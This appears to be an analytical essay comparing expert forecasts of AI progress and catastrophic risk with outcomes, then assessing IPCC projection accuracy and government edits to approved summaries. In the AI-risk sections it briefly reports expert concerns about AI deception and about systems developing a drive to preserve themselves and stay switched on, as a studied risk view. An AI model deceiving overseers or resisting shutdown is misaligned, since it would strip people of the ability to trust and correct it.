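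The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy on the short-run questions therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

The average participant easily beat a sample of the educated public but did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

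### Forecasts since 2022

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts about once a month. It began publishing in November 2025 with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that the project should map each group's views and the reasons behind them. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the project can also show how their views change.

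Several of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts can already be checked against results. In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

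*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares more of the forecasts with outcomes. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other panellists expected less. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI scored 53% a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how widely the panel had disagreed about that test.

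Todd has long argued that AI is advancing quickly, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so a separate exercise is a useful check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey about the coming year. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

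| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
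| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI test scores quite well, perhaps because many of them already believed that the recent fast trend would continue. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected it later. Although the forecasters as a group were unusually ready to believe in fast progress, they predicted only about half the actual revenue.

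Experts made their biggest error in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The school-level results are not in doubt. Several systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

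Todd blames two habits for forecasts, including Todd's own, that underestimated the pace of AI progress. After progress sped up in 2024, many forecasters predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. They also projected test scores by adding percentage points when they should have thought in multiples. On some tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so scores that have barely moved can soon climb fast.

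The errors went in both directions. In Todd's tally, heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions were mostly right, but its predictions about politics and culture were mostly wrong.

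Experts who predict test scores well may not be good at predicting harm, which depends on politics and human behaviour as well as on what models can do. The early evidence on forecasts of dangerous abilities is not encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had crossed a threshold for biological risk in early 2025, but most experts had predicted 2030 or later. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, which Epoch AI's forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

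Experts may also have underestimated how soon governments would act. In mid-2026 the median expert on the panel gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) doesn't count this as restricting an initial release, because the company had already released the models. The later request that OpenAI limit the early release of GPT-5.6 comes closer to qualifying.

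### Dates for human-level AI

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will match people at everything depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. An official who quoted only one of the 2023 survey's dates would give an incomplete account of the experts' views.

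The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost. It counts AGI as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has. This rule lets researchers settle questions that have no clear test, but it can confuse readers. When it launched the panel, the institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

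*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In one contest in summer 2026, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. In spring 2025 the gap was about 20 points (full series in Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A government could soon get cheap forecasts without convening experts. But officials choosing between policies need answers to conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident, and Alexander notes that it is less clear how well AI handles these.

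### Two ways of pooling judgement

Taking a median is the simplest way to combine forecasts. The Delphi method also lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. They answer anonymously and give reasons, read a summary of what the others wrote, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The anonymity reduces a famous member's influence on the group.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They also did better than ordinary face-to-face groups in five of eight studies. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about specialists predicting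 a new technology.

Delphi gives equal weight to every expert's answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test has perhaps ten or twenty questions from the field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts answer each question with a low, a middle and a high value, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

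With twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. By a statistical test, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 83% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.83. Another expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, and the counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly only about once in 700,000 tries, so the score is practically zero.

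The organisers set each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since an expert can always include the right answer by giving very wide ones. Anyone whose calibration falls below a set cutoff gets no weight, whatever their reputation.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure combining calibration and precision, weighting experts beat treating them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. Weighting scored better because it produced much narrower ranges, though its calibration was somewhat worse. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier checked fewer studies and found no reliable advantage. Weighting probably helps when the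 test questions resemble the real ones and there are enough of them to separate good experts from lucky ones.

An AI panel could write such questions about next year's test scores, revenue or reported cybercrime. The method would be much less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would have had little systematic effect on the estimate. The method might also make a panel less widely accepted, because it can give zero weight to a country's only representative or to a Nobel laureate.

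### What 272 experts thought in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Delphi study of AI risk. In three rounds in late 2025, a panel of 272 experts from around the world rated 24 kinds of risk for the next five years. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

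The experts expected dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, to cause the most severe harm if organisations carried on as they were. Competition between developers ranked next, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, but held developers and governments most responsible for acting.

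The experts gave no combined probability for the 18 risks. Taken literally, their answers are compatible with anything from a 21.5% to an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The high figure, 1 − 0.9¹⁸, assumes that the risks are independent and that each has a 10% chance. The low figure assumes that the risks overlap completely, so that the chance of any catastrophe is no more than that of the most likely one, dangerous capabilities. The risks are not independent, and their definitions do overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit two of them.

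The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked a similar question in mid-2026 and was less alarmed. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these forecasts imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. That is lower than the other panel's figure for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though it covers harm from any AI cause.

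Differences in method explain some of the gap. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot, while the later panel's are medians. The Delphi study also counted harm to institutions. But a government that consulted only one of the two groups would have formed a very different view of the risk depending on which one it chose.

Saeri and colleagues give a margin of error of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5%. This range describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, so a large enough panel could shrink it to almost nothing even if that opinion were badly wrong. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, since experts who read "catastrophic" differently may still agree on which risks are worse. A study with 272 experts, many of them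 listed as authors, is also useful to anyone who wants to cite expert opinion in support of a policy, and they would find it easier to quote the percentages than to explain the warning.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. People in the other see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

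The two groups also know different things. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers knew less about some standard machine learning methods.

Explaining the basic concepts might help people talk to each other, as Field suggests, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, while people who find the idea silly soon stop reading. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

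The two camps are closer than their labels imply. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that a 1% chance of disaster is worth working on but that an estimate of 20% is exaggerated.

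Surveys also cover what experts want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and no later event could show it to be correct.

### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

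The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there is no set of similar past cases to calculate from, as insurers have with car crashes. Nor is there a theory of how AI would destroy humanity comparable to the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to act on it when forecasters disagree so widely and can't explain their numbers in a way that others can check.

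They add that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help, because scoring rules barely penalise errors about very rare events. The tournament's forecasts of AI extinction by the end of the century could be scored only if it didn't happen, since otherwise nobody would be left to score them. The specialists' 3% would then earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% a score of about 0.00001, both close to the perfect score of 0. A person who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then favour the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Telling them apart with any confidence would take something like a hundred independent risks of the same size.

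One reply is that a government that refuses to use numbers still has to decide, and will rely on words like "remote" or "serious" that hide the same guesses. Scott Alexander made this case a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that a percentage is a clearer way to say how likely you think something is. A shared set of estimates also lets people see where they disagree.

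Defenders can also point out that forecasters do well on many questions about unique events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, which found that pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But those forecasts were made only hours to years ahead, and the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The result supports numerical forecasts of next year's cyberattacks much more than numerical forecasts of extinction by 2100.

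A more promising approach is to break a catastrophe into steps. In 1975 American engineers estimated the risk of a nuclear reactor accident by listing the failures that could lead to one, estimating the probability of each, and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) examines whether analysts can do the same for AI. For a cyberattack, they might estimate how likely an attacker is to obtain a capable model, get into a network, and cause damage before anyone responds. They could test some of these estimates against experiments and real incidents.

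Risk is harder to estimate for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor, because engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, while the AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on the best method, and say that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts even for the separate steps. Developers can't wait for agreement, because the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already calls on makers of the most advanced models to estimate such risks using the "state of the art", a term it does not define.

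How much the forecasts' unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would eliminate the risk of extinction, and a government thinks the rule is worth adopting if that risk is above 0.1%. The specialists' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above that threshold, so the government would adopt the rule whichever group is right. If the threshold were 10%, it would reject the rule on either estimate. The disagreement matters only when the threshold is between 0.38% and 3%, and then the expert evidence can't determine whether to adopt the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, recommending policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

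Their criticism is stronger against a single figure quoted as what experts believe than against forecasts of the smaller disasters and warning signs that might come first. The panel's 2026 forecasts include cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which the median expert expects to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists. Specialists gave a 9% chance that he will, and superforecasters gave 1%.

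## How accurate is the IPCC, and what does government approval change?

Most AI forecasts with known results are less than five years old, but the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, so researchers can compare its early projections with decades of measured temperatures and sea levels. Governments also play an unusually large part in the IPCC's work, because their delegates must agree on every sentence of a report's summary. Researchers can compare drafts with the approved summaries to study what governments changed separately from how accurate the experts' projections were.

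### From outline to approved summary

Three working groups share the subject. One covers the physical science, one the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and one mitigation, which means limiting the change itself. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report goes through these steps:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then approve it, which settles what the chapters will cover.
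2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors assess published research and write drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary.
4. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, to approve the summary for policymakers line by line.
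5. Governments accept the full report without going through it line by line.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend the sessions, calls the three rounds of review "exhaustive". Hicks and Ward record that the 2013 physical science report had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and over 600 other contributors. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*, the review editors advise the author teams on handling reviewers' comments.

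IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to describe how certain they are. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. When they can estimate a probability, they also use a likelihood term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
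| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In principle, anyone could check how well calibrated these terms are. Of twenty findings that the IPCC calls very likely, no more than about two should turn out to be false. But many findings concern the causes of past warming or conditions in 2100, so no event will soon show whether they are true.

Governments examine a text more closely when they approve it than when they accept it. Accepting a report means agreeing that its chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject (IPCC 2024). Apart from minor editing, authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary. Outsiders may find this suspicious because they would expect the summary to follow the chapters. In 1995 governments agreed, over Saudi and Kuwaiti objections, that the evidence suggested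 a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, then revised it, and critics accused him of corrupting the science. The IPCC replied that he had followed its rules.

During approval, the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters, but they can't make governments keep a statement in the summary just because the chapters support it. In 2007, delegates from China and Saudi Arabia objected to a statement of "very high confidence" that regional climate change was already affecting many natural systems. Authors protested that the evidence supported it, but the finding stayed only without any statement of confidence.

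### Temperature projections

A projection of warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. Scientists can get the physics right and still project the wrong temperature if people burn less coal than expected. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore tested 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with and without a correction for emissions.

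Without the correction, 10 of the 17 were consistent with measured warming, four were too warm and three too cool. The correction uses forcing, which is the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real climate, the researchers calculated

Implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.75°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.5°C. The projection was half as large again as the actual warming, yet the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model had the physics right. With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

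Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect match scores 1, and a projection no better than assuming constant temperature scores 0. A score of 0.63 means that the projected warming trend differed from the actual trend by about 37%.

| IPCC report | Period tested | Skill, uncorrected | Skill, corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
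| Second (1996) | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The 1990 report projected too much warming largely because its projected forcing grew 55% faster than actual forcing. The scores for 2001 and 2007 cover short periods and have wide margins of error. Across all the models, the researchers found no systematic tendency to project too much or too little warming.

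Once the world is warming, it is easy to forecast better than a rule that assumes no change. The projections from the 1970s passed a harder test, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. For the later IPCC reports, simply extending the recent trend would probably have been accurate too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on AI and other risks, the average participant was less accurate than simple rules like these.

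IPCC authors had to decide whether to trust the newest climate models for their 2021 report. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, also by Zeke Hausfather, finds that on average these models warm about 23–25% faster than the world has since 1970. A minority of "hot models" that respond very strongly to carbon dioxide pulled the average up. Instead of using the raw average, the IPCC authors published their own assessed projections, which were close to those of the previous generation of models. This took expert analysis that pooling forecasts cannot supply, and it looked right at the time. But the world has warmed at about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, faster than most of the older models projected. Hausfather thinks natural variation explains part of this, and that it is too early to say whether the hot models were right.

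### Are the official projections now too low?

Two studies published in 2026 reach different answers. Both estimate the transient climate response, which is how much warmer the world would be at the moment carbon dioxide had doubled, if it rose by 1% a year. (That would take about 70 years.)

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, estimate a stronger climate response than the IPCC did. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, arrive at almost exactly the IPCC's estimate.

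| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2021 report) | 1.8°C | 1.2–2.4°C |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | 2.25°C | 1.9–2.6°C |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.81°C | 1.28–2.33°C |

The studies all use measured warming to judge which climate models are more reliable, because models that simulate more warming in recent decades also tend to project more in the future. Boardman and colleagues extended the measurements to 2024, including two record years, and the estimate barely changed.

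Gyuleva and colleagues argue that measured warming is a biased test of climate models, because natural variation, including a cool spell in the eastern Pacific, held temperatures down in recent decades and made the more sensitive models look worse than they were. They removed an estimate of this effect. They also used satellite measurements, available since 2001, of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, and these too favoured the more sensitive models.

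The disagreement is therefore largely about how much slow natural variation has hidden. Boardman and colleagues' main method leaves out variation that lasts longer than about eleven years, although they checked its effect and judged it small.

*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) treats the higher estimate as settled. The 25% comes from dividing 2.25°C by 1.8°C. Gyuleva told Aris that the result still needed to be confirmed by other evidence, and the climate scientist Drew Shindell was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models. The higher estimate is within the range the IPCC published. If it is correct, the IPCC's best estimate was too low, but a government that had planned for the whole range would have been prepared.

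### Sea level and the "least drama" claim

The IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection was more accurate in total than in its parts. It put the most likely rise over the next 30 years at almost 8 cm. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared this with satellite measurements, which show a rise of about 9 cm. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* calls the projections remarkably accurate, but adds that they underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm, which partly offset the ice-sheet error. The errors may not offset each other in future, because ice sheets could contribute much more later in the century.

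In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argue that such errors follow a pattern in which climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", although critics often call them alarmist. They attribute this to the norms of the profession. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they expect a false alarm to hurt their reputation more than a missed danger would.

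The IPCC's 2007 report shows how an assessment can understate a danger without anyone hiding anything. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The report stated openly that this range excluded any future speeding-up of ice flow, because the IPCC could not find a basis for estimating it in the published research. But leaving out a process because nobody can quantify it has the same effect on the headline range as setting it to zero. The need for consensus makes such omissions more likely, since experts who can't agree on how large a danger is may be able to agree only on omitting it.

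Later work also suggests that the IPCC's upper sea-level figures have been too low. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *IPCC Projections of 2100 Sea-level Rise May Be Too Conservative* summarises research that used past temperatures and rates of sea-level rise to conclude that the IPCC's maximum of 1.1 metres by 2100 was an underestimate. According to the organisation's summary of an April 2026 paper, ice-sheet models still can't capture some of the processes involved (International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, 2026). The organisation campaigns on the dangers of melting ice, so it has a reason to pick out such papers. Individual studies have generally given higher upper figures than the IPCC, although differences in the percentiles reported may explain part of the gap.

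The temperature record does not fit the claim of "least drama" nearly as well. The 1990 report projected too much warming, and Hausfather and colleagues found no bias towards projecting too much or too little. A 2010 review by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency also counts against the claim. It checked 32 of the IPCC's conclusions about regional effects and found them broadly sound, but noted that the IPCC had picked out the most important harmful effects without clearly saying so.

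Brysse and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the IPCC has been too cautious about processes that scientists understand poorly and that could make matters much worse, but there is little sign of this bias for well-understood quantities. The IPCC has since adjusted its practice. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea-level rise that reached about 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, with low confidence. Readers could thus learn about the danger even though the authors could not agree on its probability.

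None of these errors appears to come from government approval. The projections are made in the chapters, which governments do not edit line by line, and the 2007 report left out faster ice flow because of the state of the research at the time.

### What governments change

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final texts. Government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary they tracked from start to finish, authors made most of the changes before the approval session, in response to governments' written comments. Those changes mainly improved clarity and rigour, while changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, added examples and nuances of judgement. Summaries shrank only where the subject was politically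 sensitive and delegates could not agree.

The main example was the 2014 mitigation summary, in which the authors' draft included figures that grouped countries by income. The figures showed emissions growing fast in upper-middle-income countries, including China, while emissions in rich countries had roughly levelled off. Under the 1992 climate convention, a fixed list of developed countries carried the heaviest duties. Negotiators were due to agree a new treaty in Paris the following year, and several developing countries feared that the income grouping would be used to argue for giving them new duties. They refused to accept the figures at the approval session in Berlin, and the authors had to remove them.

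The figures stayed in the underlying chapters and in the technical summary, a longer text for specialists, so anyone who looked could still find them. But they no longer had the governments' agreement, and few ministers read technical summaries.

Delegates at the same session cut the section on international cooperation even more heavily. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter it summarized, complained in an open letter that they had removed almost three-quarters of the text because they would accept nothing uncomfortable for any one government. He thought the remaining text was accurate but contained little information for policymakers.

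Some IPCC authors disagreed about whether the deletions were wrong. David Victor and colleagues, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), regretted the loss of information that governments needed. Navroz Dubash and colleagues, in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), replied in effect that grouping countries by income is a political choice, even if every number is correct. Their argument resembles Agarwal and Narain's objection that counting all carbon alike favours some policies over others. It is a good reason to show the data in several ways, but a weaker reason to omit country groups altogether.

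More recent sessions have drawn similar complaints. In 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the latest synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, based on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message.

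Because authors can veto false statements, governments influence the summary mostly through omissions. An approved summary can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and checking each sentence against the evidence would not reveal the problem. Similarly, the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model reports every result truthfully but gains by choosing what to investigate.

Comparing drafts with final texts probably understates how much influence governments have. The book chapter *Politics of approval* describes the approval session as governments' last opportunity to influence a report, after they have elected the bureau, approved the outline, nominated authors and reviewed drafts. Authors also know from experience which figures governments will object to, and may leave them out of the draft. But Mach and colleagues found that some of the governments' earlier comments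 improve the text, so not every change does damage.

### What governments' approval gains

Supporters of approval argue that a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates agreed to word by word. In treaty talks, negotiators can then treat the findings as common ground and argue about what to do.

The IPCC (2025) says its 2023 synthesis report provided "direct scientific input" to the first global stocktake, the review of progress that countries carry out under the Paris Agreement. The IPCC has an interest in saying so, but the formal decision that countries adopted in Dubai in December 2023 supports the claim. In it, nearly 200 governments, including oil exporters, recognised that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Those figures come from the IPCC's approved summary.

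A decision can remain in force after an agreed number in it has gone out of date. The IPCC's mitigation working group collected 1,202 scenarios of future emissions and judged that 97 of them would keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Most of the scenarios assumed rapid emissions cuts after 2020, which did not happen. In *Updated IPCC emissions scenarios no longer limit warming to 1.5°C*, Smith, Sanderson and Sandstad (2025) updated them with recent emissions and observations. None now stays below 1.5°C throughout, and only a handful still count as low-overshoot.

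Governments can also distance themselves from a text they approved. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The United States has since withdrawn from the IPCC, which put the panel's budget under heavy pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026).

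The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that approval gives negotiators wording they can reuse and makes the science more awkward to disown. Approval does not bind a government that is willing to accept the political consequences. We can't tell from the Dubai decision how much of this is due to approval, because there is no comparable climate panel without government approval. A better test would be whether negotiators cite approved findings more often than equally well-supported ones that appear only in the chapters.

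### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in a part of a report that governments had not gone through line by line. A chapter in the 2007 report on the effects of climate change gave a very high chance that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner". Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview with one scientist. Reviewers questioned the passage, but it stayed in. When an Indian government report disputed the alarm about the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its estimate was poorly substantiated.

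The date did not appear in the summary for policymakers. If it had, line-by-line approval might well have caught the error, since Indian and Chinese delegates would have had good reason to ask where the number came from. Government scrutiny can remove errors as well as inconvenient facts, though this is only one case. The case also shows a danger of having a strong reputation, because the chair defended the panel's standing when he should have checked the date's source.

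The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review its procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process was successful overall, but it called for clearer rules on using sources outside scientific journals and asked that review editors make sure authors answered serious criticism. It criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. It also recommended a policy on conflicts of interest, shorter terms for the panel's leaders, and written comments from governments before approval sessions.

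At a meeting in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures, including those for the review process and approval sessions. The reforms clearly addressed the causes of the glacier error. It is harder to tell whether they reduced the number of errors, because that would require checking reports from before and after the reforms equally thoroughly.

The Dutch agency's check, which came out of the same controversy, found that the 2007 report had put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, when the correct figure is 26%. The agency itself had supplied the wrong number, which shows that even a careful panel's accuracy depends on its sources.

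### The dispute over the next reports

Governments have now failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the next three IPCC reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes Antigua and Barbuda's delegation as saying that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable at all. The main question is whether all three reports should be ready by the end of the second global stocktake, at a UN conference in late 2028. At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

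| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

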